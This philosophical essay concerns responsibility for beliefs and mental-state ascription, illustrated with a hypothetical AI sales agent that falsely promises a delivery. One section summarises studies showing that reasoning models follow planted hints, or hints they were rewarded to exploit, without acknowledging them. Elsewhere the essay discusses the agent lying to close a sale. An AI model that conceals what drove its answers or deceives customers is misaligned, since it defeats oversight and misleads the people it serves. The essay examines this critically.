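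Hubbs illustrates the dispute with a racist attitude that its holder knows is unsupported. Suppose a shop manager sincerely believes that customers of a certain race are as honest as anyone else, yet he feels uneasy when they come in and follows them around. On Shoemaker's approach, the unease reflects badly on the manager, but there may be no point in asking him to justify it, because he already agrees that nothing justifies it. Smith would say that the manager's stated belief does not settle what he regards as a reason. He may be taking a customer's race as a reason to distrust her without being fully aware of it. If so, she can properly ask him what about her made him suspicious.

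The right description depends on how the unease affects the rest of what he thinks and does. If he overlooks a white customer's missing receipt but takes a black customer's as a sign of theft, he is treating race as evidence. He has in effect made a judgement about the black customer that contradicts his stated belief. If the unease is only a tightness in his stomach that never influences how he treats anyone, there is much less reason to think it contains a judgement. Smith concedes that experiments have not yet settled whether such quick reactions embody judgements.

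Even then, the question would have a point. The manager can't stop feeling uneasy by deciding to, but he can admit that the feeling is unjustified and let a colleague decide whom to watch. Hieronymi describes this as managing one's mind from the outside, as one might manage an allergy. So Hubbs's reply rebuts the claim that the demand is senseless, but it does not show that the unease reflects the manager's own view of anything.

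Luvisotto (2021), in *An aretaic account of responsibility for beliefs*, makes attributability the core of responsibility for belief. On her view, a person is responsible for a belief if it expresses her sensitivity to reasons, as shaped by her values. She gives the example of someone who thinks Auckland is the capital of New Zealand. His belief is false and unjustified, yet it is unclear that anyone would blame him. The manager's distrust may be no worse supported, but it matters far more because of what it shows about him. Hieronymi can accept this, since she allows that we are answerable for many things that deserve no praise or blame. But the example shows that bad reasons alone don't explain why some beliefs are so much worse than others.

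### Whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that moved it

Unlike the woman who has no reasons to give, language models can produce fluent reasons for almost anything, but those reasons may have had little to do with what they did. Osborne says that a demand for reasons concerns the reasons a belief is actually based on, not merely those that could justify it. Suppose the sales agent tells the customer that it promised Friday because the supplier usually delivers within two days. That may be a respectable reason, but if the agent wrote the message to close the sale, it has not answered her question.

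Researchers can test this by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. In the Anthropic study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and another put the answer in the question's metadata. When a hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

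In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model on questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded it for giving those answers. The model learned to follow the hints in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six training set-ups it mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found a similar problem without planting anything. They asked models whether one thing was, say, larger than another, and then asked again with the two swapped. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave plausible arguments each time. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

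Newer models have replaced all of these, and the rates varied so much that no single rate should be taken to describe language models in general. The hint experiment doesn't rule out that a model's stated reasons influenced its answer. But the models answered differently without the hint, so their stated reasons were not the whole explanation, and someone who read only those reasons would have missed the hint's effect.

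People make similar mistakes about themselves. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best pair of stockings from a row of four identical pairs. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost all the shoppers denied that it had mattered. Smith discusses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's related claim that people often make up justifications for their moral attitudes after forming them. Anscombe ties acting intentionally to knowing why one acts, and Speaks raises the objection that a self-deceived person can act intentionally and be wrong about why.

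An inaccurate explanation therefore doesn't show that a model is not answerable, since by that standard many shoppers would not be answerable either. But one of Hubbs's two purposes for asking "Why?" may fail, because the customer can't rely on the agent's reply to find out what led it to act. She can still ask the agent to defend or withdraw its promise.

Hieronymi's remark about giving up a belief suggests a test of whether an agent's stated reasons matter. Suppose the agent says that it promised Friday because the stock record lists three seals. If the manager shows the agent that the record lists none, it should withdraw the promise. If it repeats the promise and gives a new reason each time he refutes the last, the promise probably doesn't depend on those reasons. He would also have to raise some bad objections, since an agent that gives way to every challenge would pass the test without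 weighing any reasons.

### Who is being asked

On Saturday the customer writes in a chat window on the firm's website, "You told me the seal would arrive on Friday. Why?" The screen looks the same as before, but "you" could refer to any of at least five candidates.

| Who made the promise | What follows when the customer complains on Saturday |
|---|---|
| The trained model | The same model replies, unless the firm has replaced it. It remembers nothing of Thursday's conversation unless someone gives it the log. |
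| The running copy that produced the message | Another copy will probably reply, much as another clerk might pick up the telephone. |
| The character that the firm calls its assistant | The same character replies, even if the firm changed the model overnight. |
| The conversation in which the promise appeared | A new conversation is a different party. The original can reply only if she reopens the old one. |
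| The company | The company is still there and has the log, whichever system replies. |

It is hard to say what the trained model has settled, although it seems a natural choice for the believer because it persists. It may be telling one customer that seals are in stock while telling another that there are none, and it may also be working for a rival firm with a different warehouse. If all these statements express one believer's beliefs, that believer is inconsistent. Treating each running copy as a separate believer creates too many believers. A company's servers can pass a conversation from one copy to another between messages, so the customer could have been talking to several believers on Thursday, although the stock record, the instructions and the reasons stayed the same throughout.

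The character best matches the customer's impression. She thinks she is dealing with the firm's assistant and expects it to stand by what it said. But a character can be a poor guide to the reasons behind a message. If the firm's instructions describe a cheerful assistant who always puts customers first, the system may explain the promise in those terms regardless of what produced it. Shevlin's objection that role-play needs an actor also applies here, since the character's stated reasons may be part of the role.

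A single conversation fits Hieronymi's account best. Some philosophers treat each conversation as a separate agent, and the promise, the reading of the stock record and any reasoning about the sale all happened in this one. If anything settled whether to promise Friday, it was whatever agent the conversation sustained. Awkwardly, the customer's chance of getting an answer from the right party then depends on whether she can reopen Thursday's chat. If she can't, she is like someone complaining about a clerk who has left the firm. A colleague can read the file and apologise, but can't say from her own knowledge why the clerk did it.

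This could change if the firm gives the agent a lasting record of its promises. The agent could then try on Saturday to keep the promise it made on Thursday. Asking it to disavow the promise would also have some point, because what it admits on Saturday could affect what it does on Monday. But the record does not guarantee that the agent knows why it made the promise. Suppose the customer and the manager each open a new conversation with the same log and ask for the reason. One is told that a record was outdated, and the other that the agent misread the customer's order. At least one explanation must be wrong, and both may be guesses based on the log. If the firm asked in a hundred such conversations and the explanations differed widely, few of them could be accurate.

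The company can instead explain why it used this agent, what it told the agent to aim for and whether anyone checked the agent's promises against the stock. It can also change the instructions and send the customer a seal. It can do all this without having intended to deceive her, and its reasons for using the agent may have been good. If she wants to know why the agent wrote "Friday" after reading "none in stock", the company has to investigate, just as it would if a clerk had lied without telling anyone.

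## What people do when they ascribe a mental state

After the company's investigation, the manager has to write a report. He could write that the agent received the words "none in stock" and then promised Friday. He could also write that it *knew* there were no seals and promised Friday anyway, which reads much more like an accusation. Claim (c), that ascribing a belief or an intention is itself a way of holding someone to something, would explain the difference. Philosophers have argued about versions of this claim since 1949. Psychologists have tested the related question of whether people blame someone because of the mental state they ascribe to him, or ascribe the state because they already blame him.

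### Hart's proposal and Geach's objection

In his 1949 essay "The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights", the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered sentences that say somebody did something. According to Duarte d'Almeida's *Geach and Ascriptivism* (2016), Hart claimed that these sentences ascribe responsibility for actions and are not primarily descriptive. Suppose a foreman looks at a cracked pump housing and says of his apprentice, "He did it." On Hart's view, the foreman is holding the apprentice responsible for the crack, and is not mainly reporting how the apprentice's arm moved. Similarly, an umpire who calls "Out!" is giving a decision.

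Hart drew on the law, where he found that concepts are often "defeasible". According to *Herbert Hart's Doctrine of Indeterminacy in Law (1949-1961)*, this means that they apply by presumption, and Hart thought that purely descriptive definitions could not capture them. For example, if a buyer and a seller have agreed on a price for a hundred seals, a court will normally presume that they have a contract. The buyer can defeat the presumption by showing that the seller lied about the seals or threatened him. "He did it" is defeasible in a similar way, since the apprentice can reply that somebody pushed him.

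Hart wrote about actions, but his proposal extends easily to mental states. Saying that a clerk knew the shelf was empty would then mainly deny her the excuse that she didn't know. She could defeat the ascription by showing that nobody had given her access to the stock record.

Peter Geach attacked this kind of theory in "Ascriptivism" (1960) and again in "Assertion" (1965). He accused Hart and other Oxford philosophers of ignoring the difference between calling a thing P and merely predicating P of it. The foreman calls the apprentice responsible when he asserts "He did it." But he can use the same words without holding anyone responsible, as in "If he did it, the firm will have to pay for a new housing." He may say this and later learn that the apprentice didn't do it.

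A theorist might reply that the words mean one thing in an assertion and another after "if". Geach's point is that ordinary reasoning rules this out. The manager might argue as follows:

1. If the agent knew that there were no seals, it lied to the customer.
2. The agent knew that there were no seals.
3. The agent therefore lied to the customer.

The argument is valid only if "knew that there were no seals" means the same in both premises. A speaker who states the first premise doesn't hold the agent to anything. If the phrase served only to hold the agent to something in the second premise, its meaning would change between the premises and the argument would be invalid. The phrase must therefore have a content that a speaker can assert, suppose, deny or ask about, and the act of holding someone responsible can't be that content.

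Hart accepted the criticism and disowned his essay. Duarte d'Almeida argues that he was wrong to do so. Geach's argument refutes the view that "he knew" has no descriptive meaning, but it doesn't rule out a claim about what people do when they assert such sentences. Someone who tells a skater "The ice is thin" is giving a warning, while someone who says "If the ice is thin, we'll go home" is not, even though "thin" means the same in both sentences. Similarly, when a manager writes "The agent knew" in reply to a complaint, the context and his purpose usually make it an accusation, but he can also write that the agent knew the customer's name without accusing it of anything.

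So if claim (c) is about assertions, it can survive Geach's objection, but only as a claim about some ascriptions. The objection doesn't affect claim (a), because someone who thinks beliefs are commitments can suppose that an agent has a belief without holding the agent to anything.

### Shaping minds and reading them

Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki hold that the main purpose of ascribing beliefs and intentions is "mindshaping", or moulding people so that they become easier to predict and work with. On the usual view, people ascribe these states mainly to find out what others already think and to predict what they will do, which psychologists call mindreading. McGeer and Zawidzki accept that people read minds too, but think that mindreading works as well as it does only because of mindshaping. In *The Complementarity of Mindshaping and Mindreading*, Peters rejects three common arguments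 for their view.

One argument is that mindreading would be too hard without social norms. A man who raises his hand may intend to greet a friend, hail a taxi or call a waiter. Any behaviour fits countless combinations of beliefs and intentions, and each combination fits countless things he might do next. An observer could not work through them all in time. Social norms reduce the possibilities because people learn what someone with a given belief or intention is supposed to do, and they mostly do it.

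McGeer and Zawidzki also point to what happens when an ascription fails. If a clerk says there are seals in stock and a minute later says there are none, the customer objects and expects the clerk to sort out the contradiction, instead of just revising her opinion of what the clerk believes. McGeer and Zawidzki think this reaction makes most sense if ascribing the belief was a way of shaping the clerk's behaviour.

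The remaining argument is that ascribing a mental state to someone can lead them to have it. In one of Peters's examples, a cabinetmaker wrongly believes that his son wants to follow him into the trade. He gives the boy a plane and a chisel, teaches him to use them and praises his efforts. The boy enjoys the attention, practises to keep it and gradually comes to want to be a cabinetmaker. Peters cites a review by the psychologist Lee Jussim, which found that such self-fulfilling prophecies do occur and are occasionally powerful, but that their effects are often moderate and short-lived.

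Peters replies that stereotypes can also narrow down what someone might be thinking. They are often accurate because they reflect how people already are, not because they have moulded anyone. He thinks objecting to a contradiction makes just as much sense if ascriptions serve both to shape minds and to read them. The cabinetmaker's belief about his son changed the boy, but the cabinetmaker was still trying to say what the boy wanted.

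Peters argues that ascribing a belief to someone, rather than just saying the words, means judging that she has it. Nobody can judge something true by deciding to, so an ascriber needs some evidence of what the other person already thinks. McGeer and Zawidzki could answer that what she has said is evidence enough, since it settles what she is committed to. Peters responds that if a speaker seems unconvinced by her own claim, listeners will hesitate to treat her as committed to it. Seeming unconvinced is a reason to doubt that she believes the claim, but it is doubtful that it makes her any less committed. A clerk who promises in a hesitant voice to deliver the seal on Friday has still made a promise, even if she doesn't believe the seal will come.

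Peters also argues that shaping depends on reading. In a 1975 experiment by Richard Miller and colleagues, adults repeatedly told some children that they ought to be tidy and told others that they *were* tidy. Children told that they ought to be tidy littered somewhat less for a while, then as much as a control group again. Those told that they were tidy littered much less, and the change lasted. Other studies found that teachers' expectations influenced pupils mainly when the teachers were certain of them. Peters concludes that an ascription shapes people most strongly when the ascriber is convinced that it is already true.

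In these experiments, the children only had to take the remark as a report. They didn't have to be tidy already, and the adults didn't have to believe that they were. If everyone understood "You are tidy" as a polite way of saying "Be tidy", it would presumably work no better than the instruction did. Teachers can also be certain of an ascription that is wrong. So ascriptions may be able to shape people without being accurate, but much of their effect depends on the general assumption that people who make them are trying to be accurate. This is a serious difficulty for the view that ascriptions mainly hold people to standards and only incidentally describe them.

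### Sally, George and two concepts of belief

In *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition*, Westra suggests that people use two concepts of belief, only one of which is mainly for holding people to something. He compares two believers. One is Sally, from a standard test of children's understanding of minds, who puts her marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. We expect Sally to look in the basket when she comes back, because she believes her marble is there. If she goes straight to the box instead, we conclude we were wrong about what she believed.

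George, a supporter of the QAnon conspiracy theory, told a television interviewer in 2021 that Donald Trump was still president. Westra thinks that if George had admitted to the interviewer that Trump was not running the government, his fellow believers would probably have accused him of disloyalty, and might have shunned him, rather than calmly correcting their opinion of what he believed. People would not react this way to Sally if she changed her mind about a marble.

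Westra calls the concept we apply to Sally "epistemic belief". People use it to keep track of what others take to be true, so that they can predict and interpret others' behavior. The concept George's friends apply to him is "symbolic belief", which people use to signal which community they belong to and to check that other members follow its norms.

Some of the evidence comes from the words people choose. Lawn signs in the United States that begin "In this house, we believe" would sound half-hearted if they began "we think". Larisa Heiphetz and colleagues asked people to complete short stories in which someone held that aspirin was not a cure, either because prayer worked better or because aspirin had not worked in the past. People were much more likely to choose "believes" for the religious version and "thinks" for the other. A later study found a similar pattern in English, Fante, Thai,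 Mandarin and Bislama. In experiments by Wesley Buckwalter and colleagues, people read about Karen, a student whose parents taught her that the sun goes round the earth. She gives the correct answers in her physics class but remains ambivalent. People who agreed that such a character knew the fact in question were more willing to say that "on some level" she *thinks* it than that she *believes* it.

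These studies are good evidence that English speakers and others distinguish a matter-of-fact attitude from a more committed or emotional one. They are less direct evidence about rebukes, because nobody in them criticised a believer for a lapse, and the reaction of George's friends is only Westra's prediction.

If Westra is right, claim (c) fits George much better than Sally. An AI agent's belief about its stock is like Sally's belief about her marble. If the agent unexpectedly orders more seals, the manager will conclude that it doesn't take the shelf to be full after all. Yet if the agent tells a customer that there are plenty of seals and then tells her that there are none, she will complain. Both cases concern the same mundane subject, so Westra's distinction between the two concepts doesn't explain why the manager and the customer react differently.

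A better explanation is that the agent has told someone something. If Sally had assured a friend that the marble was in the basket and then gone to the box herself, the friend could fairly ask why she had said so. The friend would be objecting to what Sally said, and could do so even without ascribing any belief to her. McGeer and Zawidzki's example of the clerk who contradicts herself also involves assertions. Brandom's account of assertion explains the customer's objection to the clerk without implying that every belief ascription holds someone to a commitment.

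### The chairman and the environment

An experiment that the philosopher Joshua Knobe published in 2003 suggests that people don't fully separate working out what someone thought from deciding whether to blame him. Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman says that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers. The second story is the same except that the programme will *help* the environment, and it does.

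Of the people who read about the harm, 82 per cent said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23 per cent of those who read about the help said he had helped it intentionally. Philosophers call this difference the Knobe effect or the side-effect effect. In both stories, the chairman foresees the side effect and is indifferent to the environment, so people's view of whether a result is good or bad seems to affect whether they call it intentional.

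One explanation is that blame helps to produce the ascription: people want to condemn the chairman, so they describe what he did in a way that justifies condemning him. But people may instead be responding to how the chairman treats his reasons. When the programme will do harm, he has a reason to stop and overrides it, whereas a benefit is a reason to do what he is doing anyway. In calling the harm intentional, people may be recording that he overrode a reason. A norm would still affect the ascription, because only someone who thinks that companies should not damage the environment will see the damage as a reason to stop. But that person could call the harm intentional without first blaming anyone.

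Knobe's percentages fit both explanations. They also concern the word "intentionally", which people can apply to things that nobody aimed at. The chairman intended to make money, and someone can say that he harmed the environment intentionally without thinking that he intended to harm it. The experiment is therefore not direct evidence about how people ascribe intentions, and it is even less direct as evidence about how they ascribe beliefs.

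### How far blame follows the ascribed state

Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review many other experiments on this question. Several support the view that blame depends on the mental state people ascribe. Fiery Cushman found that people judged an action's wrongness mainly by how much the agent wanted to cause harm and believed he would, whether or not he succeeded. They gave results much more weight when deciding how much blame or punishment he deserved. So two equally reckless drivers may seem to have acted equally wrongly, but the one who hits somebody will receive more blame.

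Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery found two reasons why worse results bring more blame. When the harm was severe, people thought the agent had been more careless, and this made them blame him more. They also chose harsher penalties for severe harm even after the researchers controlled for how careless the agent seemed. A customer whose machine stood idle all weekend may therefore judge the sales agent more severely than a customer who had a spare seal in a drawer, partly because she thinks the agent was more careless and partly just because she lost more.

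People's opinion of someone's character can also affect the mental states they attribute to him. In a 1992 study by Mark Alicke, a driver caused an accident while speeding home. Some people read that he wanted to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and others that he wanted to hide cocaine. Those who read about the cocaine attributed worse mental states to him, such as recklessness. They may have blamed him first and then looked for a mental state to justify the blame. But a man who keeps cocaine in his house may also be more likely to take risks on the road, in which case they were reasoning from weak evidence.

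That explanation is less plausible when wrongdoers differ only in their group. Kupfer and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which people judged wrongdoers from their own political or racial group or from another one. Participants had the same information about both, but they attributed more intention to members of the other group and blamed them more. In another study, reading that a violation was accidental or had a good reason reduced blame among strong partisans in the United States less when the wrongdoer supported the other party.

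Studies of distracted people suggest that ascribing a mental state is nevertheless distinct from assigning blame. People who did a second task while judging a story could still tell whether the agent had caused harm on purpose or by accident, but they judged accidental harm more harshly than people who were not distracted. The two groups therefore reached different verdicts despite ascribing the same states. Similarly, young children often judge by results even when they understand what someone intended, perhaps because they think people should take care to avoid harm.

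Kupfer and colleagues explain these variations by what people stand to gain or lose. Finding out what someone was thinking takes effort, so people do it, and give the answer weight, when it is likely to be useful. For example, they are more forgiving of unintended harm by a relative than by a stranger because they have more to lose from condemning a relative wrongly. This theory fits a wide range of findings, but its assumptions about gains and losses could easily be adjusted to fit almost any result. Kupfer and colleagues also warn that most of the experiments use short, clear stories, cartoons or puppets, whereas evidence about real people's mental states is often subtle and ambiguous, so they expect mental states to affect people's judgments even less outside the laboratory.

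### Knowledge and blame in humans, companies and robots

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested whether people treat an AI system's mental states in the same way. They recruited 614 people online in the United States and analysed the answers of the 513 who passed an attention check and didn't rush. Each person read a story in which Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that increases the yield but pollutes the groundwater.

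The researchers varied three details to make twelve versions of the story. Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company called Jarvis Ltd., or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions". Jarvis either knew about the pollution or did not. Either a dry season left many people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered. People rated on seven-point scales how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and how far they agreed that Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it.

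For each detail, the table gives partial eta squared, the share of the variation in people's answers associated with that detail after excluding variation due to the other details.

| What people rated | Share that went with whether the story said Jarvis knew | Share that went with the kind of agent |
|---|---|---|
| How wrong the action was | 19% | Less than 1%, not significant |
| How much blame Jarvis deserved | 22% | 4% |
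| Whether Jarvis knew | 57% | Not significant |
| Whether Jarvis wanted the pollution | 13% | Not significant |

How much people blamed Jarvis depended far more on whether Jarvis knew than on whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. Each person read a randomly assigned version of the story, so the difference in blame must be due to the difference between the versions. This is better evidence than a correlation between ratings would be, and it supports the view that people base blame on the mental state they ascribe to an agent, even when the agent is a robot.

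The experiment is weaker evidence about whether people ascribe knowledge to robots at all. Participants had read in the story that Jarvis knew, so those who agreed may only have been repeating what they had read. To test whether people meant "knew" only metaphorically, Stuart and Kneer also offered the statements that Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks, that Jarvis had information about the pollution, and that Jarvis was aware of it. If people credited robots with only pretend knowledge, they should have preferred the quotation marks or "had information" for the robot, but they did not. However, people who accept a story's premises just to answer questions about it have no reason to qualify them.

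The question about desire is more informative because the story didn't say what Jarvis wanted. People thought it more likely that Jarvis wanted the pollution if Jarvis knew about it, and the kind of agent made no significant difference. But even when Jarvis knew, the average answers for all three agents were below the midpoint of the scale. So people were about as reluctant to say that the human wanted to poison the water as to say that the robot did.

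Surprisingly, in the stories where people fell ill, the robot received less blame than the human or the company, and less than the robot in the stories where nobody fell ill. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. They suggest that when harm occurs, people look for a responsible human and don't want the robot to distract from that person. They also suggest that people blame in order to change behaviour, and that after a disaster they would rather change the behaviour of whoever was in charge of the robot.

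People who read about the illness also tended to rate the robot's knowledge lower, although the story made it clear that the robot knew. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people blamed the robot less because they credited it with less knowledge. But people looking for a human to blame might instead have played down what the robot knew. Each version had only about 43 readers. The difference in blame was only just significant when the robot knew and not quite significant when it didn't, and the drop in knowledge ratings also fell just short of significance. This evidence is too weak to rely on much without a replication.

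Other experiments have given mixed results. In an earlier study, Kneer found that people were as willing to say that a robot had lied and intended to deceive as to say this of a human, and they blamed both to similar degrees. This case is close to that of the false promise about the seal. In a study by Jaime Banks, people attributed the same mental states to robots and humans that behaved alike, but about 60 per cent said no when she asked them directly whether a particular robot had a mind.

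Banks's participants might seem to have ascribed states that they didn't believe the robot had. Datteri (2025), in *Folk-Ontological Stances Towards Robots and Psychological Human Likeness*, notes that few studies of how people interact with robots have set out to find what people believe about whether robots have minds. Datteri also questions many researchers' assumption that people can attribute a belief to a robot without thinking that it really has one, arguing that on a plausible understanding of "attribute", attributing a belief to a robot already involves believing something about it. Someone who says "The robot thinks the door is open" may believe that the robot has a mind. She may believe only that something non-mental in the robot makes her remark true, or that the remark is true within a kind of story. Or she may accept the remark without believing it, in order to predict what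 the robot will do, as one might accept a premise for the sake of argument.

The same tick on a questionnaire could reflect any of these cases, but the differences between them matter for claim (c). Someone who accepts, for the sake of prediction, that a robot wants to turn left hasn't held the robot to any standard by doing so. A researcher would need to ask what people take their answers to imply, for example whether the robot should have to explain itself or whether they would feel cheated by it.

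### When the wording supplies the mental state

Companies often describe their systems as understanding, knowing or trying. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) tested whether such descriptions influence whom people hold responsible. Students at the University of South Carolina read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for the common cold. Several patients went to hospital and one died. One version presented the model as an agent that "tried" to give accurate advice based on what it "knew" about users, and made an error. The other presented it as an instrument that a company had designed to give advice based on the company's data. The students rated the responsibility of the model, the company and the patients from 1 to 100.

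The researchers recruited 157 students and analysed the answers of the 122 who finished and could recall the main events. These students gave the company an average responsibility rating of 71, the model 49 and the patients 42. The wording made almost no difference to the model's average rating, which was 50 in the agent version and 49 in the instrument version. But the ratings were bunched at 0, 50 and 100, so the averages are not very informative. In a more suitable analysis, only students who had little experience with AI held the model more responsible in the agent version than in the instrument version.

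In the same analysis, the agent version made students hold the company less responsible, especially if they had more experience. Yet the company's raw average was slightly higher in that version, at 72 against 69, so the effect appears only after adjusting for experience. Half the students rated their own experience at 10 out of 100 or less. The agent version also differed from the other version by using mental verbs, making the model the subject of most sentences and including an explicit statement that the model had made an error. Because these changes were made together, the experiment cannot show whether "knew" and "tried" contributed to the effect.

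In a dissertation, Petersen (2025) reports that agentive wording can increase the responsibility people assign to AI systems for good results as well as bad ones. This is some reason to doubt that the wording works only by making people want to blame the system. It may instead lead readers to picture the system as something that acts and can therefore earn credit or blame. In that case, a press release that says a model "understands" its users could affect how people assign responsibility even if its writer had no thought of holding the model to anything. Claim (c) is about what speakers do, so an effect on readers that the speaker neither intends nor notices is at most loosely related to it.

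Much of the mental-state wording in a conversation with a language model comes from the model itself. A customer who asks the sales agent about the seal may read "I thought we had three" or "I'm sorry, I promised you Friday." Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that coherent and responsive text can give the impression of a mind behind it, and that knowing one is talking to a computer may not stop people from responding as if it had one. If so, the customer may ascribe beliefs to the agent before considering whether it can have any. A story about an imaginary robot called Jarvis will not show how that would happen.

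*Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable* reports an experiment in which 40 undergraduates each spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. They then played a game for a $20 prize, and Robovie wrongly told them that they had not done well enough to win. In 50-minute interviews afterwards, 65 per cent held the robot morally accountable to some degree. On average, participants held it less accountable than they would have held a person, but more than a vending machine. Many also described Robovie as having mental and emotional attributes. Because the interviews came after the loss, these participants may have thought Robovie had thoughts or feelings while they were chatting with it, or only once they wanted to complain about the money.

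## Whether mental states matter mainly for their normative role

People need mental words to accuse a sales agent of lying, but they could perhaps forecast its next message without them. This contrast makes claim (b), that beliefs and intentions matter mainly for their normative role, attractive. The case for it can take the form of three premises:

1. Whatever people predict by ascribing beliefs and intentions, they could in principle predict without them.
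2. Nobody can make sense of lying, promising, excusing or giving reasons without them.
3. A concept matters for the work that nothing else can do.

If all three are true, beliefs and intentions matter mainly for judging behaviour, even if they are ordinary facts like a driver's blood alcohol level.

### Predicting without beliefs

An AI sales agent runs on computer chips, and someone who knew the state of every circuit could work out its next message without considering what it believed. The same seems true of people if their bodies obey the laws of physics. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) calls this method of prediction the physical stance. He contrasts it with the intentional stance and with the design stance, which people take when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

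Dennett develops an objection of Robert Nozick's into a story about Martian physicists. They can predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days in advance by tracking particles, without ever thinking of anyone as buying or selling. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. But the market would have responded the same way if he had used other words or if a colleague had placed the order. Martians who do not see this have missed a real pattern, because all these movements are ways of ordering 500 shares.

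Jonathan Bennett makes a similar point about animals in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those behaviours. They belong together because in each case the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it some.

The Martian story shows that prediction is only part of the explanatory role. The Martians could calculate what would have happened if the broker had used other words, and do the same for his colleague, but they could not say why the answer was the same each time. The story does not refute the first premise as it stands, since the Martians do predict everything. But if the premise covers only prediction, the argument leaves out much of what beliefs explain, and the premise is false if it covers explanation too.

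The premise would also wrongly imply that erosion doesn't matter to geology, since a physicist could in principle predict, without mentioning erosion, everything that geologists use it to predict. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) make a related point against the claim that a language model is "just" a text predictor. They note that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but is also worth a hundred dollars.

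A defender of the first premise might appeal to neuroscience instead of physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997, revised 2025) describes Paul Churchland's view that everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a bad theory of behaviour that a mature science of the brain should replace. If he is right, people could predict one another better without such talk. But critics of everyday psychology also compare it to the theory that witches cause disease. If there are no beliefs, nobody has ever told a lie, and accusing someone of lying is as mistaken as accusing her of witchcraft. So this defence would also undermine the normative role of mental states.

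### A town that judges by outcomes alone

The second premise is more plausible. Imagine a trading town where people judge conduct only by its results. A seller whose message causes a buyer to lose a weekend's work must pay for it. Nobody asks what the seller thought or wanted, and saying "I didn't know" doesn't change what she owes. The townspeople would reach the same verdict on all four versions of the Friday message, because they cannot distinguish between the lie, the honest mistake, the careless mistake and the garbled message.

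The town can still have a custom much like promising, under which anyone who says "I will deliver on Friday" must deliver or pay. But it has no way to distinguish between a seller who was prevented from delivering and one who never meant to.

The townspeople could recover some of these distinctions by looking at outward conduct as well as results. The agent's log shows whether it opened the stock record, which separates the careless agent from the one that relied on outdated information. Comparing its draft with the message the customer received would reveal the software fault. They could also make it an offence to contradict the last record one has read. This would cover the agent that read "none in stock" and wrote Friday. But it would also cover an agent that read "none in stock", then read a supplier's email saying that a box of seals would arrive on Thursday, and promised Friday in good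 faith. The town could add an exception for suppliers' emails, but it would then need another rule for emails the agent had recognised as fake. Each amendment brings the offence closer to depending on what the agent took to be true.

The second premise therefore holds for lying and for excuses based on ignorance, though a simple form of promising might survive without mental states. But without attributing mental states, the town would lose a way to prevent repeated mistakes as well as the ability to blame people fairly. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) suggests that understanding intentional behaviour in AI systems can help people distinguish between sources of harm. The garbled message calls for a software repair, the outdated record for a stock count and the unchecked promise for a new checking routine. The lie probably calls for a change in what the agent aims at. If the townspeople never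 ask which of these happened, the same mistake may happen again. Preventing a repetition therefore depends on the explanatory role of the agent's beliefs and intentions, which also matter to the verdict.

Bariach (2026), in *Why AI Doesn't Need A 'Mind' To Matter*, argues that what AI agents do matters whether or not they have minds. The essay discusses Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents are supposed to post. Many people who read Moltbook wondered whether the agents had inner lives, while security researchers worried that they might leak personal information. Bariach's argument is sensible advice about danger. It may seem close to the town's policy, but it differs from judging by outcomes alone, because Bariach wants people to attend to what a system is disposed to do, including the goals it reliably pursues. On a purely behavioural version of Schwitzgebel's view, a rich enough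 pattern of such dispositions is a set of beliefs and desires.

### Work that nothing else can do

The third premise rests on a confusion between being irreplaceable and being important. A thing can matter a great deal for work that something else could also do. Suppose the parts firm owns a van and a lorry. Either can carry seals, but only the lorry is big enough for pump housings. If nine-tenths of the lorry's loads are seals, it would be odd to say that the lorry matters to the firm mainly for carrying housings.

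The normative role may be what is most *distinctive* of beliefs and intentions, as a defender could say, but claim (b) is about what they mainly matter for. Assessing it requires comparing what people would lose without each role. If people stopped judging one another by their beliefs, they would lose the distinctions that the trading town lacks, but they could still use beliefs to predict behaviour. If beliefs and intentions no longer explained anything, people would lose most of those judgements too. On Davidson's account, for example, nobody could truly say that the agent wrote Friday *in order to* close the sale.

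McGeer and Zawidzki would object that prediction also depends on the normative role, because holding one another to norms makes people easier to predict. This is a good reason to think the normative role improves prediction among people, but it is less persuasive for believers whom nobody holds to norms.

### The dog and the enemy

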